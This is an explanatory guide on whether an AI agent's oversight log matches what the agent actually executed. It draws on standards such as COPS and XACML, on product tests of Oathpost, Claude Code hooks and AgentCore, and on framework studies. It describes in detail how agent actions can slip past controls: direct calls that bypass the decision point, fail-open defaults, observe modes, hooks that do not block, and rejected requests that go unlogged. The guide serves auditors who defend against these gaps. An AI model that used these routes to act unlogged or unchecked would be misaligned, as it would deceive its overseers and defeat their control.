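# Checking Whether an AI Agent's Oversight Log Matches What the Agent Executed

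## What an oversight log records, and how it can differ from what ran

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database, an email account or a payment system. An organisation that runs agents usually places a control between the agent and those tools. The control checks each proposed action against a policy, the organisation's own set of rules, and logs which actions the policy allowed and which it denied. The organisation later gives this oversight log to an auditor, customer or regulator who asks what the agent did and on whose authority. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, starting in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Shaw, 2026, *No Decision Without a Record*).

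An oversight log mostly records decisions, and a decision is a separate event from the action it concerns. People who build these systems sometimes treat the two as the same. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a safety layer for agents that run on a user's own computer. Each entry in its log records the time, the runtime, the decision, the mechanism that made it, and the tool or command concerned. No field records the result, yet *AgentWall* calls the log "a ground-truth record of agent execution". The decision and the action may nearly always agree, but the entry would look the same if they did not.

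### The path of one tool call

In an invented example, a shop runs a support agent that can issue refunds. The policy allows refunds of up to $300 on orders that arrived within the last 30 days and denies all others. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the agent starts to refund $240 on order 7731.

The refund begins as a tool call, which is text the model produces to request that a named tool run with given arguments. Here the call names the refund tool and gives the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet. The model may also tell the customer that the refund is done, but that message is weak evidence of anything outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, illustrates the distinction with a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying the flight is booked, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists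 in the database.

The harness, which comes next, is the software that drives the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. It usually writes the record of the run as well. It has direct information about the call the model produced, the request sent and the reply received, but not about anything that happens after that reply. If the payment service replies "accepted" and drops the refund an hour later, the harness's entry still reads "accepted". The harness also has no information about work that a tool starts on its own, such as a script that opens its own connection to the payment service.

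Before the tool runs, the harness or a library inside it sends the call to the decision point, the component that evaluates a proposed action against the policy and returns allow, deny or ask a person. The decision point can log what it received and returned in a decision record. In Oathpost, the product that Shaw tested, this record holds the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an operation id, which lets someone match the request with its record later. The record covers nothing after the decision, partly because Oathpost commits it to its database before sending the answer. At that point, the refund has not run and may never run.

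The enforcement point acts on the decision point's answer by letting the call through or stopping it. In the version of Oathpost that Shaw ran, the enforcement point was a client library wrapped around the tool function, but it can also be a gateway or proxy on the network. The enforcement point can log which answer it received and whether the call went ahead, while a log written only by the decision point contains neither fact.

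Then the tool runs, and the payment service moves 240 dollars. The service can write its own entry, as Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose for every tool and service in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. Their proposal is a draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and has no standing as a standard. Service records show the request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". But the service has no copy of the shop's policy, so unless the request carries some proof of the decision, it cannot distinguish a refund that the policy denied from any other refund. A service can also decline to record anything, and Kühlewind and Birkholz say their architecture does not solve this problem.

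An execution record is an entry that gives what ran and the result, whether the harness or the service writes it. Decision and execution records often sit side by side. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes one timed entry for the wait on a permission decision and another for the execution. It also describes a log entry with fields for the decision, its source, any error message and the size of the result. The harness writes all of these entries, so the reader has only one account of what happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that an agent that records itself can produce useful telemetry but cannot, on its own, give a third party evidence that the operator cannot later disown.

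### Four ways the log and the execution can differ

**An action can run even though the log records it as denied.** Suppose order 7731 arrived forty-five days ago. The decision point returns "deny" and logs it, but the payment service still pays out 240 dollars. This happens when the downstream software never checks the decision, or when the operator has left the control in observe mode, which evaluates the policy and logs the result but lets every action proceed.

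In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed 59 published workflows for n8n, a tool for building automations out of linked steps. In each, they could compare the same protected step after Approve and after Reject. The step ran after Reject in four of them. Three of the four sent a customer response, queued a video or published a social post without testing the approval value. The fourth entered its rejection branch, but wrote the status "Approved" there. The replay intercepted the outgoing requests, so nothing reached a real customer. The results show that ordinary, public workflows can run a protected step whatever the approval answer, but four in 59 is not an estimate of the rate in deployed systems, because the researchers picked workflows whose approval paths they could interpret.

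A reader who trusts the log will think the control prevented this refund. Worse, the organisation counts the entry among the denials it shows as proof that its control works.

**The log records a call as allowed, but the call never ran.** In this case, the order arrived ten days ago. The decision point returns "allow", but the customer never gets the refund. The response may have been lost on the way back, or the harness may have lost the call while it was waiting for a person to review it.

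Both have occurred in tests. Shaw sent 155,946 requests to Oathpost, in most runs while crashing, freezing or cutting off something it depends on. In 287 cases the client got no answer although the log held a decision, and 4,548 answers arrived after the two-second timeout in Oathpost's client library. A library set to refuse calls when no answer comes would already have refused those calls, even if the log recorded "allow". Shaw therefore warns that the log "lists decisions, not executions".

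The other cause of a mismatch is a harness that keeps the approval but loses the approved action. In tests by Deng and colleagues, CrewAI, a framework for building agents, recorded approvals but failed to reschedule the approved step after certain pauses, so 336 of 672 approved actions never ran. Those 672 runs reuse 42 proposals in a few fixed arrangements, and the failure rate of one-half reflects those arrangements. In Google's Agent Development Kit, another framework, the researchers approved two order cancellations in a single combined reply, and only one went out. When they sent the approvals one at a time, both cancellations went out.

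If the log records a refund that never ran, the damage is modest. A clerk reads the log and wrongly assures the customer that the money is on its way. The harm is more serious when the approved action was protective, such as cancelling an order or revoking someone's access, because the order still stands or the person still has access while the log shows the action as done.

This divergence is also a reason to keep a record of decisions. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026), another individual IETF draft, points out that a log of actions alone cannot represent a permitted action that never happened, because nothing produced an entry. A reviewer can notice that the refund on order 7731 is missing because the log records the "allow".

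**An action can run with no log entry.** The payment service pays the 240 dollars, but the oversight log has nothing about order 7731. Perhaps the agent also has a command line and a stored payment key, and its script contacted the payment service directly without consulting the decision point. Or perhaps the decision point answered, but the entry was lost afterwards. Shaw deliberately produced this second case by setting the database to confirm each write before it reached the disk, then crashing the database. Across five runs, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received.

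An auditor who searches the log for the order finds no entry and wrongly concludes that the agent made no refund. Unlike every other divergence, a missing entry leaves nothing in the log to question, so the auditor can detect it only by checking a source outside the log, such as the payment service's own list of refunds.

**The call ran with arguments other than those recorded.** For example, the log holds an "allow" for 240 dollars on order 7731, but the payment service paid 420 dollars, or paid 240 dollars on someone else's order. Software between the decision and the tool may have filled in a default or changed a field, or the call that ran may have been an older version of the one a person finally approved. Deng and colleagues saw something close to this with bank transfers in Agno, another agent framework. A user approved one transfer, then withdrew it and approved another in its place.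 In all four such episodes, with each of three models, Agno executed the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new instruction.

This is probably the easiest of the four to miss, since the log and the payment service each show one refund, at the same minute, by the same agent. Counting entries won't reveal the discrepancy. Someone has to compare the amounts and order numbers, which the log may not contain. According to Anthropic, Claude Code leaves tool arguments out of its logs unless an administrator turns them on. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with a database call logged without its query or the data it returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. If no record gives the refund amount, nobody can tell whether it stayed under 300 dollars. Nian and colleagues class such a case as undecidable, a third result alongside compliance and violation.

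### Three questions inside "is the log reliable?"

A log's reliability can refer to its integrity, completeness or enforcement, so someone who asks whether a log is reliable may get an honest answer about only one of these. Integrity means that entries have not changed since the software wrote them. Completeness means that every event of the stated kind has an entry. Enforcement means that the recorded decision took effect. According to Shaw, most work on such logs concerns integrity, usually with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one so that later edits can be detected.

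A hash chain can verify even when the log is incomplete, because the check covers only the entries that exist. The chain still verified in all five of Shaw's runs with lost decisions, because the missing entries were the newest and losing them only shortened the chain. The check also can't detect the refund that went straight to the payment service, because that refund never had an entry. *Disclosure Evidence* (Dogru, 2026), an IETF draft about agents that read databases through a gateway, says that hash chains "are silent about records that were never created". According to the draft, establishing completeness takes a second record of the same activity from a party other than the gateway.

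A log can record every decision and still omit many of the agent's actions. Except in the deliberately weakened database, Shaw found an entry for every decision that a client had received. This is a strong result about decisions, but it is no evidence that every action had a decision. Shaw explicitly assumes that every governed call goes through the decision point.

Log integrity does not establish enforcement either. In the refund example, the policy denied the refund but the payment service paid it. The "deny" entry accurately records the decision, and nobody has tampered with it or the rest of the hash chain. The mistake is to infer that the refund did not run, because that depends on how the system connects the decision to the tool. B distinguishes deployments in which the decision point also enforces, so that every call to the tool must pass through it, from advisory ones, in which the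 software receiving the decision may act regardless. In an advisory deployment, the assumption that a denied action was not executed "is not checkable" from the denial record. B would require each record to include the kind of deployment that produced it.

Completeness and enforcement can also fail independently. A workflow that ignores the approval value can still log every rejection it receives. A control can stop every call it denies while a payment key allows other calls to bypass it, leaving them out of the log. The refund paid in the wrong amount is also an enforcement failure if the log correctly shows what the decision point received, because the amount paid was not the amount the decision permitted.

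Integrity is still necessary. Nian and colleagues list it as one of five conditions for a defensible audit and say the other four depend on it, since anyone who can rewrite entries can make a log pass every other test. But a vendor who shows that a log's hashes verify has shown only that the surviving entries have not been changed.

It therefore helps to start by finding where the system around the log makes decisions and where they take effect, then work out what each entry means and how similar records have gone wrong before. The next steps are to check that every decision leaves a lasting record, compare the log with a record the agent doesn't write, and run live tests of whether the controls stop what they are reported to stop. Any claim about the agent should be judged only after those results are in.

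## Finding where a decision is made and where it takes effect

To judge whether a log entry is true, a reviewer first needs a diagram of the system that links each decision to the component that enforces it. The diagram should start with the effects, meaning whatever the agent can change in the world, and work backwards. The shop's main effect is a payment, and at least two routes lead to it: the refund tool and any script that holds the stored payment key. For each route, the reviewer marks the enforcement point (or its absence), the decision point it consults, and the component that writes the log entry. Starting from the policy is easier but riskier, because a policy covers only the routes its authors thought of.

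### From one monitor to two points

The problem is much older than AI agents. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) was a report to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances would share. The main threat was a malicious user who could write programs on the same machine. Designers had been adding controls to operating systems piece by piece, and Anderson objected that this left no way to determine where a system needed controls or whether every such place had one.

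Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a component that checks a list of what the user may access whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program. The mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

These requirements can still be used to assess an agent's control. The script with the payment key violates the requirement that the check run every time, and a check inside a program the agent can edit violates the requirement against tampering. Anderson also thought that retrofitting a system to make it secure had little chance of success, and a company attempts such a retrofit when it wraps a control around existing tools.

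In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the name "complete mediation" to the principle that a system must check every access to every object. They also explained that a design error that opens an unwanted path goes unnoticed in normal use, which rarely includes attempts at improper access. Months of clean logs are therefore weak evidence that an agent can't bypass its control, and someone has to inspect the design to find out.

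In Anderson's scheme, one mechanism both decides whether to allow an access and enforces that decision. Network engineers later separated the two jobs. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000; IETF RFC 2753) deals with routers that receive requests to reserve bandwidth. The enforcement point sits in the router, and the decision point usually runs on a separate policy server, so one server can apply the same policy for many routers.

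The split created a new way to fail, since one component could return a decision that another did not carry out. The framework that Yavatkar and colleagues published 26 years ago includes two rules that limit this. First, the enforcement point must contact the decision point even when a request carries no policy information, so that nobody can avoid the check by leaving that information out. If a local check has already refused the request, the enforcement point may skip the rest of the process, but it must still report the refusal. Second, if the policy approves a reservation but the router lacks the capacity for it, the decision point must be informed. The same mismatch occurs when a log records a refund as allowed but the refund never ran.

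The framework lets the decision point change an earlier decision at any time, so a drawing of an agent system should also show how a withdrawal reaches the enforcement point. The framework also permits routers with no policy control, on the assumption that routers at the network's boundary do the checking. An agent's tools often work this way, so the drawing should show which components check requests. For example, the shop's payment service pays whoever presents a valid key, which is safe only if every route to the service passes through a component that does the checking.

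*Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2020, brought the same split into general corporate security. The architecture grants no trust based on network location and requires a policy decision for every access. The component that makes the decision also logs it, while other components open or close the connection, so this log too is a record of decisions.

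### COPS and the message that reports back

Durham, Boyle and colleagues (2000), in *The COPS (Common Open Policy Service) Protocol*, specified how the two points should communicate. The enforcement point first sends a Request message containing a handle, which is an identifier for that request. The decision point replies with a Decision message under the same handle. The enforcement point can then send a Report State message, also under that handle, which gives one of three results:

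- **Success:** the enforcement point carried out the decision.
- **Failure:** it could not carry out the decision.
- **Accounting:** an update on something already in place, such as usage for billing.

Each decision gets at most one such reply, and the replies for a given handle go back in the order the decisions arrived, so a reader can match each reply to its decision.

If the shop used this design, the decision point could log "allow" for the refund on order 7731 and then "failure" under the same handle. A clerk who read both entries would tell the customer that no money is coming yet. Without the failure report, the clerk would see only the "allow" entry.

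COPS requires a report only under what it calls configuration, where the decision point sends rules to the device and the device must report whether it installed them. Under outsourcing, the device sends each event to the decision point as it happens, and a report is optional. An agent that submits each tool call for approval is much closer to outsourcing, so COPS would make its reports optional. A missing report could then mean either that the action failed or that this type of client never sends reports.

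A mandatory report can still be wrong, because the enforcement point reports on its own work. COPS messages can carry a sequence number and a keyed digest, a code that only a holder of a shared secret can compute. The receiver can use these to detect altered or replayed messages, but not a false "success" from a faulty enforcement point. Even a correct "success" shows only that the enforcement point let the refund through, so the payment service may still not have paid it.

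Under COPS, an enforcement point that loses its connection to the decision point should make its own decisions, and it may keep using earlier ones for a limited period. Once it reconnects, Durham and colleagues expect it to notify the decision point of events it approved locally. A log kept at the decision point will have a gap for the outage until those notices arrive, and some of the entries that fill the gap will concern decisions made at the enforcement point. A drawing that shows only the central decision point would omit these local decisions.

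### XACML and the answer that is neither yes nor no

XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language) is a standard language for writing access policies, published by the standards body OASIS. In version 3.0, the enforcement point sends a request, the decision point evaluates the policy, and the enforcement point receives the decision. The enforcement point then fulfils any extra duties attached to the decision and permits or denies access. The flow ends without a message to the decision point about what happened.

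The decision itself can take four values. Besides Permit and Deny, the decision point can return NotApplicable, if no policy covers the request, or Indeterminate, if it could not complete the evaluation, perhaps because of a network error or a missing piece of data. What the enforcement point then does depends on its type. For decisions with no extra duties attached, the rules are as follows:

| Decision returned | Base enforcement point | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
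|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Deny | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| NotApplicable | Undefined | Denies | Permits |
| Indeterminate | Undefined | Denies | Permits |

Two shops could have the same policy and identical decision logs, yet one would pay a refund marked Indeterminate and the other refuse it. A reader can't interpret that entry without knowing the enforcement point's type, which is a property of the deployment and may not appear in the log.

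NotApplicable is riskier in practice because a difference in spelling can produce it. OASIS gives the example of web addresses, where the same path can be written in several ways. If a policy lists one spelling and the request uses another, no rule matches, and an enforcement point that treats NotApplicable as Permit lets the request through. The same could happen in the shop if the policy and the harness used different names for the refund tool. OASIS strongly recommends against treating NotApplicable as Permit in open environments unless the matching rules cover every legal form of the input.

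The extra duties are called obligations, which are operations that the enforcement point must perform along with the decision. For example, the shop's policy might permit a refund on condition that the enforcement point also writes it to the finance ledger. As a general rule, XACML requires the enforcement point to deny access unless it understands and can carry out every obligation. If the ledger is offline, the refund doesn't run, even though the decision was Permit.

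The detailed rules are less strict for a permit-biased enforcement point. If a Deny comes with obligations, the enforcement point is required to deny access only if it can carry them out. For example, if a policy denies a refund and obliges the enforcement point to email the shop's manager, a literal reading lets the refund proceed when the mail server is down. That reading is hard to reconcile with the general rule, and a careful implementer would probably refuse the refund anyway, but a reviewer who finds a permit-biased enforcement point should check what it does in this case.

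These examples show that, without a return message, the decision record doesn't indicate whether a decision took effect. A Permit produces the same record whether the enforcement point carried it out, refused it over an unmet obligation, or never received it. A Deny likewise produces the same record whether or not it blocked the action. The missing information exists at the enforcement point, but somebody has to collect it there.

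A policy can partly fix this with an obligation that requires the enforcement point to write a log entry. But XACML 3.0 doesn't define any standard obligations, so the policy's author and the enforcement point's developer must agree on what each one means. In the flow OASIS describes, the enforcement point also fulfils obligations before it permits access, so the entry could show that the decision had arrived and that access was about to begin, but not the result. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a committee draft that generalises XACML beyond its original file format, keeps the decision point, the enforcement point and obligations.

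### Choosing what happens when no answer comes

XACML's biases mostly concern answers that neither permit nor deny the action. Sometimes the enforcement point gets no answer at all, for example because the decision point has crashed or the network is down. A fail-closed design then refuses the action, and a fail-open design lets it run.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny access unless specified conditions justify it. A fail-closed error is also easier to notice. If the shop's agent stops issuing refunds, customers will soon complain, but they are unlikely to report a refund they should not have received.

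The argument for failing open is that refusing an action can also do harm. An agent that cancels fraudulent orders or revokes a former employee's access should perhaps keep working while the decision point is down. It therefore makes sense to decide for each action whether to fail open, and some products allow this. Shaw describes one, Tracekit. When the component that signs its records is down, Tracekit blocks some classes of tool and lets others run, and a signed note of the gap is added later.

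A product setting called "enforce" doesn't guarantee that every call is checked before it runs. In Oathpost, one setting determines whether a role (the identity under which an agent acts) follows the policy's decisions, and another determines what happens when there is no decision. By default, the second setting lets the call run and raises an alert. An operator can therefore truthfully tell an auditor that the refund agent is in enforce mode while the agent still issues unchecked refunds during an outage.

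A request can also go unanswered while the service is running. An Oathpost worker process handles at most 64 decision requests at once and rejects any beyond that without recording them. It also returns no decision if its two policy engines disagree about a rule. To the client library, both cases look like an outage, so a fail-open agent could bypass its policy because the system was busy.

A decision can also rest on incomplete information. Oathpost keeps counts of recent calls in a separate store. If that store is down, Oathpost still returns a decision for any role that is not both enforcing and fail-closed, but it treats every count as zero. According to Shaw, the log marks the affected rules as "not evaluated" rather than as passed. A reader who looks only at the final "allow" would miss that Oathpost had not checked how many refunds the agent had already made that day.

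### Four places to intercept an agent's action

An agent's enforcement point can be in several places, and the information it receives about the action depends on its location. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes four common locations, all of which Oathpost supports. One uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to servers that offer tools. The table's last column is an inference from where each check sits.

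| Place | Position | Information available to the check | Likely blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent's code | Around each tool function, inside the agent's own process | Every argument and the tool's definition, but no network destination | Tools that nobody wrapped, and connections that a tool opens by itself |
| Gateway before a tool server | Between the agent and one MCP server | The tool's name and arguments, with the caller's identity taken from the gateway's configuration | Tools that the agent reaches by another route |
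| Network proxy | On the agent's path to the web | The destination and the top-level fields of a structured request | Local commands and file changes, and traffic that avoids the proxy |
| Coding agent's pre-tool hook | In the coding agent, just before each tool call | The tool's name and input as the coding agent reports them, plus the path or address for its own file and web tools | Whatever a command does after it starts |

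For the refund, a wrapper gives the policy the most information, since the order number and the amount are both arguments of the tool. It is also the weakest against tampering, because it runs in the same process as the agent's code and a script that the agent launches separately bypasses it.

A gateway runs outside the agent's process, so the agent can't easily alter it. But the gateway identifies callers from its own configuration. If several agents share one gateway under a single configured identity, the log may attribute all their refunds to the same caller.

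A network proxy is the most likely of the four to catch the script with the stored payment key, if the script's traffic has to go through it. It also suits agents whose code the operator doesn't control. However, it receives a web request rather than a tool call, and it has no definition of the tool behind the request. The shop may therefore have to write a second version of its refund rule, based on the payment service's address and the fields in the request.

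A hook depends on what the coding agent reports. For a shell command, the agent reports a line of text, such as an instruction to run a particular script. If the script issues a refund, the line may not contain the amount or the order number. A hook can also fail to consult the policy. Shaw found that Oathpost's hook never sent a request to the decision point if an argument contained a whole number of about nine quadrillion or more.

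Enforcement can also require changing a call's arguments before letting it through. Oathpost's decision point sometimes returns changes that the enforcement point must make, such as removing an access key. If the enforcement point permits the call but skips the change, the call that runs is not the one the policy approved. The drawing should therefore show which component applies these changes and whether any software after it can alter the arguments again.

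Many deployments use several of these places at once. One refund might pass through a wrapper and then a proxy, with a separate decision at each. A reader who doesn't know this could count the refund twice, or take the wrapper's "allow" as final when the proxy later blocked the request.

### Adding the outcome to the decision record

Some recent designs try to add the return message that XACML lacks. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes that one component, the reasoning plane, make the decision and that every component involved in enforcement add its result to the same record. The reasoning plane takes into account the agent's plan, its earlier actions in the session and the chain of people and agents who delegated the task.

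The other four planes are controls that large organisations already have. The network plane governs which services can communicate, and the identity plane issues credentials. The endpoint plane checks the machine or container in which the action runs, and the data plane limits which records the agent can reach. For a refund, these planes might allow a connection to the payment service, issue a credential that expires in minutes, confirm that the agent runs in an approved container, and restrict the agent to the records for order 7731.

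Each plane then reports success, failure or partial success, and the audit system attaches these reports to the original decision. Tallam contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which controls such as a firewall and an identity provider each make their own decisions and keep their own logs. A reviewer has to piece those logs together, and none of them covers the agent's whole plan.

The proposal is fail-closed by default, but an operator can require only some planes to report before the action proceeds and let others report afterwards, with a rollback if they fail. A rollback may be fine for a change to a customer's address, but it is much less reassuring for a refund, because the customer may already have spent the money. The reviewer should ask which planes must report before a payment goes out.

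Every plane can succeed without the action itself succeeding. A new network rule and a fresh credential only prepare for the refund, and the payment service could still decline it, so the annotated record would also need the service's own result. Tallam has tested an implementation of the policy engine at the core of the design, but argues for the design's main guarantees without formal proof and leaves a test of the full system with live agents to later work. For now, the design is a reasonable blueprint for what a record should contain, but there is little evidence about how well it would work in practice.

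### Making the two points one component

A more direct remedy is to have the same component decide on the action and perform or block it. Yavatkar and colleagues already allowed for the decision and enforcement points to sit in the same router. B, whose draft draws on experience with a system of this kind, argues that this design lets a reader rely on a denial and also shows that the decision came before the action, since the action can happen only through the decision.

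An advisory deployment can't guarantee that an action was approved before it was carried out. Suppose the shop's decision log and the payment service's list both show a refund of $240 on order 7731. The records agree that the refund was approved and paid, but they don't show which happened first. The approval might have been added after the payment to cover it.

The benefit of putting the decision point and enforcement point in one machine or program comes from leaving no other route to the action. If the shop merges the two but leaves the payment key where a script can read it, the log still omits refunds that the script issues. Moving the key into the merged component and deleting every other copy would improve the log's reliability more than the merger itself.

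Merging also has drawbacks. Large organisations have many enforcement points, and OASIS developed XACML partly because managing the policy separately at each one is expensive and unreliable. A merged component decides, enforces and writes the record, so a single bug could corrupt all three without leaving a mismatch for a reviewer to find. Merging is also often impossible across organisations, since an outside payment company is unlikely to run the shop's policy engine.

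For separate components, B suggests a way to get part of the same benefit. The decision point creates an unpredictable value for each approval, and the tool cannot act without it. If the tool's own record includes that value, anyone can later confirm that the approval came first, without trusting either side's clock. The value must work only once, or a single approval could cover any number of refunds. It must also expire, or an agent could act on an approval from months ago. The tool's owner has to cooperate, so this is easier for a company's internal services than for outside ones.

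### Questions to ask of any deployment

These points lead to five questions, which a reviewer should ask separately for each route to each important action. The last column gives the answers for Oathpost when an agent uses it through the client library, based on both Shaws' descriptions of the product.

| Question | Why it matters | Oathpost through its client library |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The record can reflect only the information that reached this component. | A separate decision point, with two policy engines that must agree |
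| Who enforces? | A denial has no effect unless this component obeys it. | The library, inside the agent's process |
| Who writes the entry? | The writer has direct knowledge of only part of the path. | The decision point writes the decision; the library records the outcome |
| When does it write the entry, relative to the action? | An early entry can't contain the result, and a crash can prevent a late one. | The decision point writes before it answers, and so before an approved call runs |
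| What happens when no answer comes? | Actions may run without any decision. | By default the call runs, and the library records that it ran without a decision |

A log written only before each action will include actions that never ran, while logging only afterwards leaves an action unrecorded if a crash comes between the action and its entry. Logging both before and after requires an extra write, but a reviewer who finds an opening entry without a closing one then knows which refund to look up at the payment service.

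To check what the system does when an answer is missing, the reviewer should ask to see the setting for each role instead of accepting a general statement that the system "fails safe". It also helps to ask who can change that setting and whether the change gets its own log entry.

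## Reading what a log entry claims

Suppose a reviewer finds a "denied" entry for a refund that the payment service paid. A common, innocent explanation is that someone had set the control to observe mode, which evaluates a policy without applying it so that operators can test the policy on real work without disrupting it. Entries written in observe mode are accurate, but a reader who looks only for the word "denied" will wrongly conclude that the action was blocked.

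### One entry, field by field

Oathpost makes a good example because its records keep the policy's answer separate from the decision that took effect. Suppose the shop has put its refund agent in observe mode, and the agent asks to refund $240 on order 7731, which arrived 45 days ago. An entry in Oathpost's style, with invented values, might look like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
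| Operation id | op-5512 | Identifies this request and no other |
| Role | refund-agent | The identity whose rules apply |
| Tool and arguments | refund, order 7731, $240 | The call as it reached the decision point |
| Rule results | amount: pass; delivery date: fail | The result of every rule, including those that passed |
| Policy version | 12 | The rules in force at the time |
| decision | DENY | The policy's answer |
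| effective_decision | ALLOW | The decision that took effect after Oathpost applied the mode |

The last two fields mean that the policy would have denied this refund, but Oathpost instructed the client to let it through. According to Shaw, Oathpost writes this pair whenever an agent in observe mode makes a call that the policy would deny. In enforce mode, both fields would read DENY. The decision point takes the mode from the policy and ignores any mode the caller sends, so an agent can't put itself into observe mode by changing its request.

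A log entry records the arguments that reached the decision point, which may differ from those the tool received. In one experiment, Shaw stripped the arguments from requests on their way to the decision point. In 97 of the 217 affected cases, the decision did not change, and only a comparison with the recorded request revealed the fault.

An effective ALLOW still doesn't show that the refund ran, because Oathpost commits the entry before it answers the client. Shaw at one point defines the effective decision as "what actually happened to the action", which is therefore too strong. Shaw's own tests used a dummy tool server that kept a separate record of whether a tool had run.

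Confusing the two decision fields is most misleading when someone counts denials. In Shaw's tests of Oathpost under failure, half the requests were rule-breaking calls by a role in observe mode, and the other half were valid calls. Searching those logs for DENY would therefore return tens of thousands of entries, none of them for a blocked call. A reviewer who hears that a control "denied 400 refunds last month" should ask which field the figure counts.

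### Log-only settings elsewhere

SELinux, the part of Linux that checks programs' access to files and other resources against a policy, has had a version of observe mode for many years. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode* explains that in permissive mode, SELinux logs accesses that violate the policy but doesn't deny them. An administrator can also apply permissive mode to a single program's domain, the label that determines what the program can access.

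Red Hat's *Denials for Permissive Domains* shows the log after a web server in a permissive domain tries to read a file that the policy forbids. SELinux's line contains "denied { read }", but a second line, for the server's system call, contains "success=yes", which means the server got access. If the domain is not permissive, the second line contains "success=no". A reader can pair the two lines by their shared event number, but a search for "denied" alone will find similar lines in both cases.

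Newer versions of SELinux also add "permissive=1" to the denial line, so a reader can identify the mode from that line alone. The number of denials still does not reliably show the number of accesses, because, according to Red Hat, permissive mode logs each denial message only once. Comparable settings in other established systems include AppLocker's audit-only mode on Windows, the dry-run option in the Gatekeeper policy controller for Kubernetes, and the report-only content policy that websites can send to browsers.

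Amazon's AgentCore, a product for agents, has two such settings, both with the value LOG_ONLY. One applies to a single policy, and the other applies to a whole policy engine (AgentCore's decision point) when an operator attaches it to a gateway. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that the engine's setting takes precedence, so a policy marked ACTIVE blocks nothing if its engine is in LOG_ONLY mode.

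AWS's sample list of policies is easy to misread. One policy, a filter for violent content, has the enforcement mode LOG_ONLY and the status ACTIVE. Another, named RefundLimit, has ACTIVE for both. Whether RefundLimit blocks excessive refunds depends on the engine's setting at the gateway. The list doesn't include that setting, and a reviewer who sees only the list might reasonably assume that the policy blocks them.

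The two settings also leave different traces. An engine in LOG_ONLY mode still computes a decision, which may be a denial, but the gateway ignores it. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes the resulting traces as showing whether tool calls "would be allowed or denied". These traces can mislead in the same way as Oathpost's decision field. A single policy in LOG_ONLY mode doesn't affect the decision, so its would-be denial appears separately, in metrics and, if the operator has turned on tracing, in the request's trace. A reader who sees only that the gateway allowed the request therefore won't learn that a policy under test would have stopped it.

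AWS counts how often a log-only policy matched a request separately from how often it would have changed the decision. The second count is the right one for would-be denials, because an enforced policy may already have denied some of the matching requests. AWS also warns that evaluation of log-only policies can be incomplete, so the absence of a match is weak evidence that the policy would not have matched.

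An operator can also switch a policy between the two modes without changing its id, name or definition, so the policy's name in an old entry doesn't show whether the policy was being enforced at the time. To find out, a reviewer needs either the mode recorded in the entry or a history of the settings.

The log in Redpanda's platform for running agents has different pitfalls. Redpanda's *Review the Audit Log* (2026) lists four outcomes (allowed, masked, partial and denied), and none of them means a denial that the operator chose not to apply. "Allowed" can mean that no policy examined the call. For certain calls by agents, a separate field reads "allowed by internal-caller exemption; no policy evaluated". A call can also be marked "denied" after the access policy permitted it, because a later content check stopped it. Filtering for "denied" leaves out calls that involved several resources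 and got permission for only some of them.

### A refusal that doesn't stop the call

Observe mode is a deliberate choice, but a refused action can also run by accident if the software that receives the refusal doesn't stop the action. The n8n workflows that continued after a rejected approval had this fault. It can also occur in Claude Code, which lets users attach their own scripts, called hooks, to events such as an upcoming tool call.

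For example, the shop's developers might write a hook to refuse any command that contacts the payment service. The script finds such a command, writes "denied" to its own log, prints an error message and ends with exit code 1, the conventional sign of failure on Unix systems. By default, Claude Code then displays an error notice and lets the command go ahead. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook that enforces a policy should use exit code 2 instead. The effect of a refusal depends on its form and its timing:

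| What the hook does | Effect on the tool call |
|---|---|
| Ends with exit code 2 before the call | Blocks it |
| Ends with exit code 0 before the call and prints a correctly formatted "deny" | Blocks it |
| Ends with exit code 1 before the call, with a plain-text message | Doesn't block it by default |
| Starts a background process that prints "deny" after Claude Code has stopped reading | Doesn't block it |
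| Ends with exit code 2 when the call needs a permission decision | None; the hook must print a "deny" instead |
| Ends with exit code 2 after the call | None; the tool has already run, and the model only receives the error message |

In every row, the script could have written the same "denied" to its own log. A reviewer of such a log should therefore also ask for the script and its settings, and check what the script returns after it writes the entry.

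Since version 2.1.295, users can make exit code 1 and other hook failures block the call by setting the onFailure option to "block". Without this setting, the result can vary between computers. On Windows, some failed hooks block the call if Git Bash is missing, but stop blocking it once someone installs Git for Windows. A test that succeeds on one developer's laptop may therefore fail on a colleague's. Anthropic also describes the filter that selects which commands trigger a hook as best-effort, and recommends Claude Code's permission system for rules that must always hold.

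### How a missing field makes a rule undecidable

A reader who understands every field in a log may still be unable to tell whether the agent followed a rule, because the log may lack a field the rule depends on. Nian and colleagues state this formally for structural policies, which are rules a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval".

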